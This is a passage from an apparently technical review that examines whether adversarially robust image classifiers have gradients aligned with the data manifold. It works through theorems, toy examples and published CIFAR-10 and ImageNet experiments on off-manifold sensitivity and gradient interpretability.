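A connected manifold is not enough, however. Suppose two classes occupy separate arcs of one circle. When the noise is small, the log-ratio gradient at an image in one arc lies along the chord to the nearest end of the other arc. If the image and that end are an angle $\theta$ apart, the chord makes an angle of $\theta/2$ with the tangent at the image, so $\rho=\sin^2(\theta/2)$. This is 0.07 for 30 degrees, 0.5 for 90 degrees and 1 for opposite points. The theorem needs the class densities to overlap, or the surface between the classes to be nearly flat. The frames halfway between the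 frog and the ship are natural photographs, but they may belong to neither class.

The way Srinivas and colleagues add noise supports a different defence of the theorem. If one autoencoder represents all classes, every image is an output of the same decoder plus noise from the same distribution, so by construction the classes share a surface and their densities decay away from it at the same rate. The theorem then holds, at least approximately, wherever the codes of the classes overlap. But it holds for the autoencoder's version of the data, and whether that version represents the real data accurately has to be tested.

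Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, found evidence that image data does not lie on a single connected manifold. They proved that a continuous generator whose input codes come from a connected region cannot produce data in separate pieces, because it must also fill the gaps between them. They then trained Wasserstein autoencoders, a type of generator, using either one for a whole dataset or one for each class, with the same total computing budget. If classes are separate pieces, one generator per class should do better. As a control, they also trained one generator for each of several random groups of images. The results are Fréchet Inception Distances, for which lower is better.

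| Dataset | One for all images | One per class | One per random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51.2 | 36.8 | 61.1 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 89.8 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 | 133.3 | 154.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 | 209.9 | 146.5 |

On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, splitting by class helped but splitting at random did not. The results on the house-number dataset are inconclusive, because random groups did best and the standard errors for the other two settings were above 12. On CIFAR-100, splitting by class made the images much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to too few images per class. When they split it into clusters of images instead, the distance fell to 134.3.

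They also estimated the number of dimensions of each class separately. The estimates varied widely between classes on every dataset, including ImageNet, except the house numbers. Classes with different dimensions cannot fill the same $k$-dimensional surface, though a lower-dimensional class could still lie inside a higher-dimensional one.

The test is indirect, because a single class may be easier to model for reasons unrelated to gaps. Also, even the better generators produced poor images on CIFAR-10, with a distance of 133. Still, the evidence is against a single surface shared by all classes, and *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites the study as support for separate class manifolds.

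This does not imply that the best classifier's gradients are perpendicular to the data manifold. The formula in step 1 can also be written as $\sum_j p(y=j\mid x)\,(s_i-s_j)$, which weights each rival class by its probability. For a photograph of one breed of dog, most of the weight falls on similar breeds, which plausibly share a surface with that breed. The theorem is therefore more credible for easily confused classes than for classes like frogs and ships.

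### When the best classifier uses the distractor

Step 3 has a gap of its own. Independence from the label does not make a pixel useless, as Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, show with two input features. The label $z$ is +1 or −1. The features are $x_1=z+\eta_1$ and $x_2=\eta_2$, where the two noise terms have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The second feature is pure noise, so it is the distractor by the definition of the sparsest mask. But it reveals part of the noise in $x_1$, and the best classifier subtracts that part. The weights of the Bayes-optimal rule, and so its gradient, are proportional to

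$$\left(1,\ -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\right).$$

Wilming and colleagues use variances of 0.8 and 0.5 in their plots. With these variances and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are about $(1,-1.01)$, so just over half of the gradient's squared length is on a feature that carries no information about the label.

The proof fails here because the distractor part of a density score is the derivative of $\log p(x_2\mid x_1,y)$, not of $\log p(x_2\mid y)$. These parts cancel only if the distractor gives no further information about the label, given the signal. This holds, for example, if signal and distractor are independent within each class. Photographs can easily violate this condition. The lawn behind a bird may be unrelated to the species, but its tint reveals the colour of the light, which helps a classifier judge the colour of the feathers.

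Statisticians call such features suppressor variables. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that many popular attribution methods, not only plain gradients, consistently assign importance to them. Wilming and colleagues also examined an alternative from Haufe and co-workers, which replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the classifier's output and so gives the distractor exactly zero. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended the idea to non-linear classifiers by applying it to a linear approximation around each image. A map that shows only the signal can therefore be computed, but in these cases it is not the gradient of the best classifier.

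### Planted distractors

The experiments on distractors use trained networks. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with large gradients matter more for classification. They adapted remove-and-retrain, training one new network on only the top $k$% of each image's pixels by gradient size and another on only the bottom $k$%. They call the first network's accuracy minus the second's DiffROAR, which is zero on average for a random ranking.

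The datasets were house numbers, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, which has 80,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, the difference was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, so the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful than those with the smallest. Adversarially trained networks had positive differences, which grew with the attack budget used in training. On house numbers with $k=10\%$, robust networks scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than ordinary ones.

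Real photographs don't come with a record of which pixels are informative, so Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which those pixels are known. Each image stacks two 28 × 28 pixel blocks in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other always contains the same square pattern of lines. Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and their predictions hardly ever changed when the researchers blanked out the pattern. Yet the gradients of the ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the robust networks highlighted only the digit. So two classifiers can be almost perfect on the data and still have very different gradients, as one would expect if the data don't determine how a classifier behaves off the manifold.

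Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to *feature leakage*, meaning that an ordinary network's gradient also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. When they put the digit at the top of every image, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

They also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified dataset. In its smallest version, each image has ten values. One of the first five, chosen at random, is the label (+1 or −1), and the other nine are zero. For a very wide two-layer network, some classifier with the largest possible margin has a gradient that is equally large at all five positions where the label can appear and zero at the other five. In their experiment, an ordinary network's gradient had this pattern, while an adversarially trained network's gradient was concentrated at the position that held the label.

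The best possible classifier leaks too, but less. Add a little Gaussian noise to this dataset and take an image with +1 in the first position. The density score of its own class is close to zero there. The nearest images of the other class have −1 in one of the other four positions, so the density score of that class points to the average of the four. The difference is proportional to

$$\left(1,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac14,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0\right).$$

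The Bayes-optimal classifier has one fifth of its squared gradient length on the distractor's positions in this image, compared with four fifths for the ordinary network. The proof does not account for this because it applies one image's mask to the density scores of all classes, and the signals of other classes may be elsewhere. In this dataset, a network whose gradient is confined to the label's position is less like the Bayes-optimal classifier than it appears.

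Srinivas and colleagues made their own version of BlockMNIST by placing the letter "A" above or below a handwritten digit in 56 × 28 pixel images. They trained one ResNet-18 normally and another against attacks of limited L2 norm. They then added noise to the digit alone or to the letter alone, and measured how much each changed the output. The ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit. The robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter, and its gradients looked meaningful.

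They take this as evidence that robust gradients align with the signal manifold. But this result cannot distinguish the signal manifold from the data manifold, because the letter is always the same "A" and only its position varies, so noise on it is off both manifolds. The fixed pattern in BlockMNIST has the same limitation. A letter that varied in slant and thickness would give a sharper test, because changes to its shape would be on the data manifold but off the signal manifold, and only the signal account predicts that a robust network ignores them.

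### Datasets without a distractor

Srinivas and colleagues concede that some datasets have no distractor. In plain MNIST, the whole digit is informative and the background is blank. In datasets with many diverse classes, the background is correlated with the label. Their example is a mixture of natural photographs and images of deep space, where the remaining pixels depend on the class no matter which pixels are chosen as the signal. They attribute the problem partly to defining the signal by whole pixels, and suggest that a definition based on more general directions might avoid it.

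ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, is the kind of dataset the concession covers. Fish tend to appear in water and ploughs in fields, so the sparsest mask may have to cover the entire photograph. If it does, the signal manifold is the same as the data manifold, and the theorem implies only that the best classifier's gradients are tangent to the data manifold. Even that result requires the classes to share the data manifold.

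The theorem then gives no reason to expect a larger gradient on the object than on its surroundings. Srinivas and colleagues accept that without a distractor, even the Bayes-optimal classifier's gradients need not be interpretable, meaning that they need not pick out particular features. If a robust ImageNet network's gradient outlines a dog and leaves out the lawn, something else must explain it, such as the penalty on small but widespread sensitivity or the strong edges around the animal.

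## Does robust training remove off-manifold sensitivity first?

Srinivas and colleagues hypothesize that robust training makes a network insensitive off the manifold, and this hypothesis does not depend on their theorem about the Bayes-optimal classifier. They expect a mild penalty to remove only off-manifold sensitivity, and a severe penalty to reduce on-manifold sensitivity as well. For this to happen, ordinary training must leave the network sensitive off the manifold.

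### What the data leave open

Accurate outputs on natural images put no constraint on the derivatives across the manifold. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved this for any smooth function on the manifold and any smooth choice of perpendicular derivatives along it. Some smooth function on the whole pixel space has exactly those values and those derivatives. Near any point, one can choose coordinates in which the manifold is the set where the last $d-k$ coordinates are zero. The function is then

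$$F(x)=f(x_1,\dots,x_k)+\sum_{i>k}v_i\,x_i .$$

The sum is zero on the manifold for any choice of the $v_i$, and its derivative in the $i$th perpendicular direction is $v_i$. The rest of the proof combines these local pieces into one function.

Anders and colleagues wanted to show that people can forge explanations. For any classifier and any target picture, there is another classifier that gives the same output on every natural image but has a gradient that matches the target with a mean squared error of at most $k/d$, once both are scaled so that no entry exceeds 0.5. They also trained copies of networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to keep the original outputs while their gradients took the shape of the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. Projecting the gradients onto an estimated tangent space made the forged and original versions look similar again, and made both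 less noisy. Anders and colleagues attribute the noise in ordinary gradients to components that training does not determine and that are therefore "essentially chosen at random".

The theorem guarantees that classifiers with arbitrary off-manifold gradients exist. Whether training finds them depends on the starting weights, the learning algorithm and any penalty.

### Where ordinary training ends up

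The simplest answer is that the off-manifold part of the gradient is left over from the random starting weights. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved this for data in a flat subspace and a two-layer network that trains only its first layer. Each update to a neuron's weights is a combination of training inputs, so it lies in the subspace. The perpendicular part of every weight vector keeps its initial value however long training lasts. The input gradient is a weighted sum of the weight vectors of the active neurons, so it inherits this random part. If $a$ is the fraction of neurons active at an input, then with high probability

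$$\|Q_x\nabla f\|\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{a\,(d-k)}{2d}} .$$

With half the neurons active, $d=3{,}072$ and $k=128$, the bound is 0.49.

Melamed and colleagues also proved that moving along a single off-manifold direction can change the predicted label of any input in the subspace. The result requires many more off-manifold dimensions than neurons, so for CIFAR-10, which has 2,944 off-manifold dimensions, it covers networks of at most eight neurons. They regard this requirement as a limitation of their proof technique.

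In this setting, either smaller starting weights or weight decay removes the leftover part. Weight decay, a standard penalty on the squared size of the weights, multiplies the perpendicular part by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the penalty's strength. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, about 8% remains after 50,000 steps. Melamed and colleagues also trained a three-layer network on digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller starting weights in the first layer made off-subspace attacks harder and barely affected attacks within the subspace.

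Networks trained with weight decay are still easy to attack, so leftover starting weights cannot be the whole explanation. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that Melamed and colleagues' result depends on unfinished training and large starting weights. If both layers of a two-layer network are trained to convergence, its weights become combinations of the training inputs. When the data lie in one flat subspace, these weights have no component perpendicular to it. Haldar and colleagues instead model images as several clusters, each shifted by its own small random offset. The offsets point partly out of the shared subspace, so the weights do too. In their simulations, smaller starting weights or weight decay improved robustness only slightly.

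According to their main theorem, as the number of off-manifold dimensions grows, the largest change an off-manifold attack must make to any pixel tends to zero, while the total length of the perturbation levels off. To test this, they trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels across. The estimated dimension of the data hardly changed, at 21 to 23 by one method, while the number of pixel values rose from 12,288 to 307,200. All the networks were 99% accurate, but those for larger images were easier to attack. This comparison is biased towards the theory, because a fixed limit on each pixel value allows a longer perturbation in a larger image. Their experiment on digits is more convincing because it also measured attacks by total length. They added a grey border, which contains no information, to the images. As the border grew, shorter perturbations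 fooled the network, until the effect levelled off.

Another explanation is that off-manifold sensitivity helps the network learn. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, divide training into two phases. In the first, the decision boundary moves close to the image manifold. In the second, it develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Shallow dimples are enough when the gradient perpendicular to the manifold is steep, so the network does not have to bend its boundary sharply. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further.

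To check that attacks leave the manifold, Shamir and colleagues attacked ordinary networks and divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its on-manifold part. The inverse of this ratio is $F$, the fraction in tangent space.

| Dataset | Estimated $k$ | Ratio for a random vector | Measured ratio | $F$, random | $F$, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 7.0 | 3.68 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
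| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.59 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The perturbations are mostly perpendicular to the manifold, but so are random vectors. The attacks left the manifold more than chance predicts only on CIFAR-10, and not by much. The number of off-manifold directions therefore explains most of the result, even if networks don't prefer them. The tangent spaces are also approximate. Shamir and colleagues computed them at an autoencoder's reconstruction of each image, which on CIFAR-10 lay 7.88 from the original on average, while the typical attack was only about 0.3 long.

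### Off-manifold directions that matter

In all these explanations, an ordinary network is too sensitive off the manifold. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, describe a case in which such a network relies too little on an off-manifold direction, which they define as one in which the data vary little. In their example, a classifier tells birds from insects by wing length, which varies widely and overlaps between the groups, and by the presence of a beak, which varies little but always gives the right answer.

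Gradient descent uses one step size for every direction, and the direction in which the data vary most limits how large that step can be. For logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, Haldar and colleagues show that learning along a low-variance direction takes longer by a factor of $(\sigma_{\text{on}}/\sigma_{\text{off}})^2$, where $\sigma_{\text{on}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{off}}$ are the spreads of the data on and off the manifold. With spreads of 1 and 0.1, it takes about 100 times as many steps. Training can therefore appear finished while the classifier still relies heavily on wing length and its boundary lies close to many data points.

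In this example the most robust boundary depends only on the beak, so its gradient is entirely off-manifold, whereas the hypothesis about robust training predicts the opposite. As with two classes on parallel lines, this happens because the direction that separates the classes leads off the manifold.

As evidence, Haldar and colleagues trained ordinary networks for much longer than usual. After 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, one classified about 60% of images correctly under attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255, compared with the 47.04% they cite from earlier work for an adversarially trained network. This result is surprising, and the attack may have overstated the network's robustness. It follows the gradient of the loss, which can become too small to follow once training has driven the loss almost to zero. Attacks that do not depend on that gradient would be a stronger test.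 The improvement also disappeared in networks with batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales activations during training.

### Alignment under ordinary backpropagation

A recent experiment seems to contradict the idea that ordinary training leaves off-manifold sensitivity in place. In *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 using backpropagation with no robustness objective. For each hidden layer, they computed the Jacobian of the network's output with respect to that layer's activations and measured how much of the Jacobian's variance lay along the principal components of the activations, the directions in which the activations vary most. During training, a relatively small number of components came to account for a large share of this variance.

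Their explanation uses the same fact about gradient descent as Melamed and colleagues' proof. Each update to a weight matrix is an error signal multiplied by the activations feeding into it, so everything training adds to the matrix lies in the span of past activations. Kang and colleagues note that this holds only "up to the random initial component". They describe the part of the weights that training adds, while Melamed and colleagues describe the part that it leaves untouched. Whether the gradient looks aligned depends on which part is larger.

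The finding also concerns hidden activations rather than pixels. The same reasoning applies to the first layer, whose inputs are pixels, but the span of all images is much larger than the tangent space at one image. On CIFAR-10, Melamed and colleagues needed 98 principal components to capture 90% of the variance of the images and 216 to capture 95%. A gradient confined to those 216 directions could still be mostly perpendicular to the manifold at a given image. Kang and colleagues needed substantially more components to capture the variance of the Jacobian than of the activations, partly because a substantial part of the Jacobian lies in directions in which the activations vary little. The result fits the early rise of $F$ that Bordt and colleagues saw on MNIST32, but not its later decline.

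### The argument from splitting the penalty

Robust training should remove leftover sensitivity easily, because nothing in the data requires it. Srinivas and colleagues make this argument for gradient-norm regularisation. The on-manifold and off-manifold parts of a gradient are perpendicular, so by the Pythagorean theorem the training objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\|P_x\nabla f\|^2}_{\text{on-manifold}}+\underbrace{\lambda\|Q_x\nabla f\|^2}_{\text{off-manifold}}\Big].$$

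The penalty applies equally to all directions, but the loss depends only on outputs at images on the manifold. Training can therefore reduce the off-manifold gradient without increasing the loss, whereas reducing the on-manifold gradient eventually worsens the fit, because the output must change somewhere along the manifold for the model to tell a cat from a dog.

The argument assumes that a network can change its off-manifold gradient without changing anything else. The theorem by Anders and colleagues guarantees this for unrestricted smooth functions. For any classifier with a non-zero off-manifold gradient, some smooth function has the same values on the manifold but zero perpendicular derivatives there. This function has the same loss and on-manifold gradient, but a smaller penalty. So if the data lie exactly on a manifold, any smooth function that minimises the objective must have a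 purely tangent gradient there, for every $\lambda>0$.

This proves the hypothesis for an idealised classifier, but it also predicts that any penalty, however small, would eliminate the off-manifold part completely. A gradual decline must come from something the idealisation leaves out: limited network flexibility, finite training time, or data that lie only near the manifold.

Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is about the data manifold, while their hypothesis is about the signal manifold. The gap may be small. Moving the leaves behind a bird does not change the label, so a network can lose its sensitivity to the leaves without worsening the best possible fit.

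A more serious gap is that the argument depends on measuring the gradient by its Euclidean length. Training against an adversary with a limit on each pixel's change instead penalises the sum of absolute derivatives, which does not split into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. Suppose the data in the earlier two-pixel example lie on the line through $(1,0.5)$. Among weights that fit perfectly, the Euclidean penalty selects $(0.8,0.4)$, which is exactly tangent to the line, while the sum of absolute values selects $(1,0)$, which has an off-manifold share of 0.2. The adversarial training that Srinivas and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 limits the Euclidean length of the adversary's change, so their experiments there do not cover this case.

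### The argument from linear models

The other argument uses a standard result about ridge regression, which is least-squares fitting with a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. The best weights lie in the span of the training inputs, because a component perpendicular to every input adds to the penalty without changing any prediction. For a linear model, the input gradient is the weight vector. If the data lie in a linear subspace, the gradient therefore lies in it too, and its off-manifold share is zero.

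For example, let each input have two coordinates, $(x_1,0)$, where $x_1$ has mean zero and variance 1, and let the target be $y=x_1$. The manifold is the first axis. The model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, starts from the weights $(0,0.5)$ and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}(w_1x_1-x_1)^2+L(w_1^2+w_2^2)=(w_1-1)^2+L(w_1^2+w_2^2).$$

Without a penalty, gradient descent moves $w_1$ to 1 but never changes $w_2$, because the second coordinate of every input is zero. The final weights are $(1,0.5)$, and the off-manifold share is $0.25/1.25=0.2$. With any positive $L$, the solution is

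$$\left(\frac{1}{1+L},\ 0\right).$$

The first weight is 0.91 for $L=0.1$ and 0.09 for $L=10$. A small penalty therefore removes the off-manifold weight and worsens the fit only slightly, but a large one also removes most of the useful weight.

The order in which the two weights shrink is clearer when training stops after a fixed number of steps. With learning rate $\eta$, the penalty multiplies $w_2$ by $1-2\eta L$ at each step. After 10,000 steps with $\eta=0.01$, the weights are as follows.

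| Penalty $L$ | On-manifold weight $w_1$ | Off-manifold weight $w_2$ | Off-manifold share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The off-manifold weight declines when $L$ is around $1/(2\eta T)=0.005$, where $T$ is the number of steps, and the on-manifold weight declines when $L$ is around 1, the variance of the data. Off-manifold sensitivity falls first because training is long, and it falls gradually because training is finite.

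The example also shows how noise can replace a penalty. Adding independent noise of variance $L$ to both coordinates gives an average squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}\big(w\cdot(x+u)-y\big)^2=\mathbb{E}(w\cdot x-y)^2+L\|w\|^2,$$

which is the same objective. The noise moves the data off the first axis, so the data now determine $w_2$.

Several of the papers on ordinary training explain adversarial training in a similar, informal way. Haldar, Xing and Song point out that the perturbed images fill a region with as many dimensions as the pixel space, so no off-manifold direction is left without data. Shamir and colleagues expect adversarial training to deepen the dimples, so that a larger share of the gradient lies on the manifold. They expect random noise to have a similar effect, because most of it is off-manifold. In their paper on birds and insects, Haldar and colleagues likewise argue that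 perturbations add variation off the manifold, but conclude that this helps the network learn useful off-manifold features faster. In that case, robust training would make the network more sensitive to such features.

### Limits of the linear argument

The linear argument is weak for photographs because their manifold is curved. Data on a circle around the origin span the whole plane, so the ridge regression result allows weights in any direction, even though the tangent space at each point is a line. Similarly, 50,000 varied photographs may well span all 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, in which case the result would not restrict the weights. Melamed and colleagues list curved manifolds as an open problem for their theorem.

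Ridge regression also shrinks weights along the manifold. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, it multiplies the least-squares weight on a coordinate with variance $v$ by $v/(v+L)$. With $L=0.1$, a coordinate with variance 1 keeps 91% of its weight and one with variance 0.01 keeps 9%, even if both matter equally for the target. So the penalty acts first on directions in which the data vary little, and directions off a perfectly flat manifold are the extreme case, with zero variance. A decline in off-manifold sensitivity therefore doesn't show that the directions with reduced weights were useless.

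Srinivas and colleagues extend the argument to the signal manifold by claiming that, if a coordinate is uncorrelated with the label, only a zero weight on it minimises the squared error. This claim fails for suppressor variables like the one Wilming and colleagues describe, which carry no information about the label but still get a non-zero weight in the best linear rule.

### The measurements on CIFAR-10

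The main evidence for the hypothesis is experimental. Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient-norm regularisation, randomised smoothing and adversarial training against L2-bounded attacks. They varied the strength of each objective from almost zero to far too high, and used ten random seeds. A supplement also gives results for the smoothness penalty.

To measure sensitivity, they estimated a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image with an autoencoder. They drew a random noise vector, projected it onto either the tangent space or the directions perpendicular to it, and scaled the result to a fixed length. The sensitivity was the length of the resulting change in the network's output vector.

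With little or no regularisation, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold perturbations than to on-manifold ones. As regularisation increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily, while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. Under strong regularisation, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. The pattern was the same for all three objectives.

"First" here means at a lower regularisation strength. Each point on the curves is a separately trained network, so the result does not show that a single network loses off-manifold sensitivity early in training.

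The two curves are not equally informative, because random noise is almost entirely off-manifold. If $s_{\text{on}}$ and $s_{\text{off}}$ are the root-mean-square output changes for on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations of equal length, and the perturbations are small, then unprojected noise of that length gives

$$s_{\text{all}}^2=\frac{128}{3072}\,s_{\text{on}}^2+\frac{2944}{3072}\,s_{\text{off}}^2\approx0.04\,s_{\text{on}}^2+0.96\,s_{\text{off}}^2 .$$

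A penalty on sensitivity to random noise is therefore almost entirely a penalty on $s_{\text{off}}$, so a fall in off-manifold sensitivity is close to what the training objective requires. The initially constant on-manifold sensitivity is more informative, because scaling down the network's outputs would have lowered both sensitivities in proportion.

The drop in accuracy fits the first argument, which predicts that lower on-manifold sensitivity comes with a worse fit and worse performance on new images. But accuracy would drop whatever made the classifier insensitive, because a classifier that hardly responds to movement along the manifold gives nearly the same output for every image. The argument is better supported by the finding that off-manifold sensitivity could fall substantially before accuracy collapsed.

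The curves also seem to contradict the prediction that robust training strengthens useful off-manifold features, but they don't rule it out. A random off-manifold perturbation is spread over 2,944 directions, so its component along any one of them is small. Sensitivity to a feature like the beak could rise while the average sensitivity over those directions fell.

### How tangent the gradients are

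Srinivas and colleagues describe a network as relatively off-manifold robust once its off-manifold sensitivity falls below its on-manifold sensitivity. With perturbations of equal length, this is a weak condition. A random tangent perturbation of length $r$ spreads its squared length over $k$ directions, so its mean squared effect is $r^2\|P_xg\|^2/k$, where $g$ is the gradient. For an off-manifold perturbation, the effect is $r^2\|Q_xg\|^2/(d-k)$. Dividing one by the other gives

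$$\frac{\|Q_xg\|^2}{\|P_xg\|^2}=\frac{d-k}{k}\left(\frac{s_{\text{off}}}{s_{\text{on}}}\right)^2=23\left(\frac{s_{\text{off}}}{s_{\text{on}}}\right)^2 ,$$

because $(3072-128)/128=23$. The same holds for a network with several outputs if the squares are summed over them.

| On-manifold sensitivity divided by off-manifold sensitivity | Squared off-to-on gradient ratio | Off-manifold share $\rho$ | Fraction in tangent space $F$ |
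|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 5.75 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| 4.8 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.90 |

Where the two curves cross, the gradient is no closer to the tangent space than a random vector is, and a network satisfies the definition of relative off-manifold robustness only with $\rho_1\ge0.96$. Off-manifold sensitivity must be about 4.8 times lower than on-manifold sensitivity for half of the gradient's squared length to lie in the tangent space.

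The calculation agrees with the reported starting point of the curves, where unregularised networks were more sensitive off the manifold than on it. On CIFAR-10, the attacks that Shamir and colleagues found against an ordinary network had an $F$ of about 0.18. If those attacks followed the gradient, off-manifold sensitivity was about 1.15 times on-manifold sensitivity. The comparison is approximate because the two teams used different networks and autoencoders.

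The experiments of Srinivas and colleagues are good evidence that robust training reduces off-manifold sensitivity at penalties too weak to affect on-manifold sensitivity. At the robust end, the size of the gap between the curves matters, because it would have to reach a factor of nearly five to show that most of the gradient lies in the tangent space. They establish in their discussion that the curves cross and that the gap then widens, but they do not convert the gap into an off-manifold share.

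That factor depends on the assumed dimension of the manifold. Haldar, Xing and Song estimated the dimension of CIFAR-10 at 9, 28 and 32 with three methods. With $k=28$, a half-tangent gradient would require off-manifold sensitivity more than ten times lower than on-manifold sensitivity. About 100 of the 128 directions that the autoencoder treats as tangent would then be off-manifold, so the curve for on-manifold sensitivity would partly measure off-manifold sensitivity.

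## Are the clearest gradients found at an intermediate level of robustness?

Robust training makes gradients clearer by removing off-manifold sensitivity. But in the experiments of Srinivas and colleagues, a strong enough penalty also made the networks insensitive along the manifold, and at that point the gradients stopped looking like images. The paper therefore distinguishes three regimes of robustness.

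| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Gradient at a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | High | High | High | Looks like noise |
| Bayes-aligned | Below on-manifold sensitivity | High | High | Looks like parts of the image |
| Excessive | Low | Low | Low | No longer looks like parts of the image |

The boundaries between the regimes are imprecise. The second regime begins where the two sensitivity curves cross, but at that point the gradient is still no closer to the tangent space than a random vector. A network just past the crossing therefore counts as Bayes-aligned even if its gradient looks like noise. The third regime has no numerical threshold, and Srinivas and colleagues identify it by the fall in on-manifold sensitivity and the steep loss of accuracy that usually comes with it.

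### Comparing gradients with a diffusion model

To find out where gradients are clearest, they needed a number for clarity. Ideally they would have compared each gradient with that of the Bayes-optimal classifier, but nobody has this classifier for photographs. They used the score instead. A diffusion model can supply it because it contains a denoiser $D(x,\sigma)$, a network that estimates the clean image behind a picture $x$ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The score at that noise level is

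$$\nabla_x\log p(x,\sigma)=\frac{D(x,\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2}.$$

They then measured how much the two pictures look alike with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). This metric passes both pictures through AlexNet, an early image classifier, and compares the activations:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(a,b)=\sum_l\frac{1}{n_l}\sum_p\big\|w_l\odot\big(\phi_{l,p}(a)-\phi_{l,p}(b)\big)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $\phi_{l,p}$ is the vector of activations at position $p$ of layer $l$, scaled to length 1, and $n_l$ is the number of positions. The weights $w_l$ are fitted to people's judgements of which image patches look more alike. LPIPS is 0 for identical pictures, so Srinivas and colleagues plot 1 − LPIPS, which is higher for more similar pictures.

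On CIFAR-10, similarity rose gradually with the strength of the penalty, peaked at an intermediate strength and then fell, whether the method was gradient-norm regularisation, randomised smoothing or adversarial training. On ImageNet-64x64, which contains ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the researchers used only adversarial training. Similarity rose there too, but the excessively robust networks lost both similarity and accuracy. On full-size ImageNet, the researchers used robust networks that another team had trained. None of these was excessively robust, and similarity only rose.

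The evidence for a peak comes from two datasets of small images and one network design, the ResNet-18. Three training methods produce a peak on CIFAR-10, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of any one of them. The meaning of the curve's height is less clear.

### What the similarity measures

Srinivas and colleagues used the noise levels that made the score look best, $\sigma=0.5$ on CIFAR-10 and $\sigma=1.2$ on ImageNet-64x64. They chose these before running the comparison, so they did not tune the result, but the reference for the comparison is still an image chosen for its appearance. The noise is also heavy, at 25% and 60% of the full pixel range, because these diffusion models scale pixel values from −1 to 1.

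Given a clean photograph, a denoiser set for this much noise will probably smooth away fine texture as noise. The score is then roughly the blurred photograph minus the original, which is strongest at edges and in fine detail. A gradient could match it by following edges, as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that robust gradients do. Distinguishing a gradient that matches the score from one that only follows edges would require running a plain edge map through the same comparison.

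Similarity to the score also doesn't imply similarity to the Bayes-optimal gradient. Srinivas and colleagues justify using the score as a proxy for that gradient by arguing that both lie on the data manifold. In the earlier example of two classes on one line, the density score of the first class at one point near the line was $(0.5,-3)$ and the gradient of the log-ratio was $(2,0)$, about 80 degrees apart. A classifier whose gradient matched the score there would approximate the Bayes-optimal classifier poorly, and its gradient would be far from tangent to the line.

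The CIFAR-10 comparison is also odd because it uses the sum of the gradients of all ten class scores, which Srinivas and colleagues compared with a diffusion model trained without labels. This sum has no effect on the network's predictions, which depend only on the differences between class scores. Training hardly shapes the sum either. If the last layer is linear and the training objective depends only on the class probabilities, the updates to the layer's ten weight vectors always sum to zero, so the sum of the vectors keeps its random initial direction.

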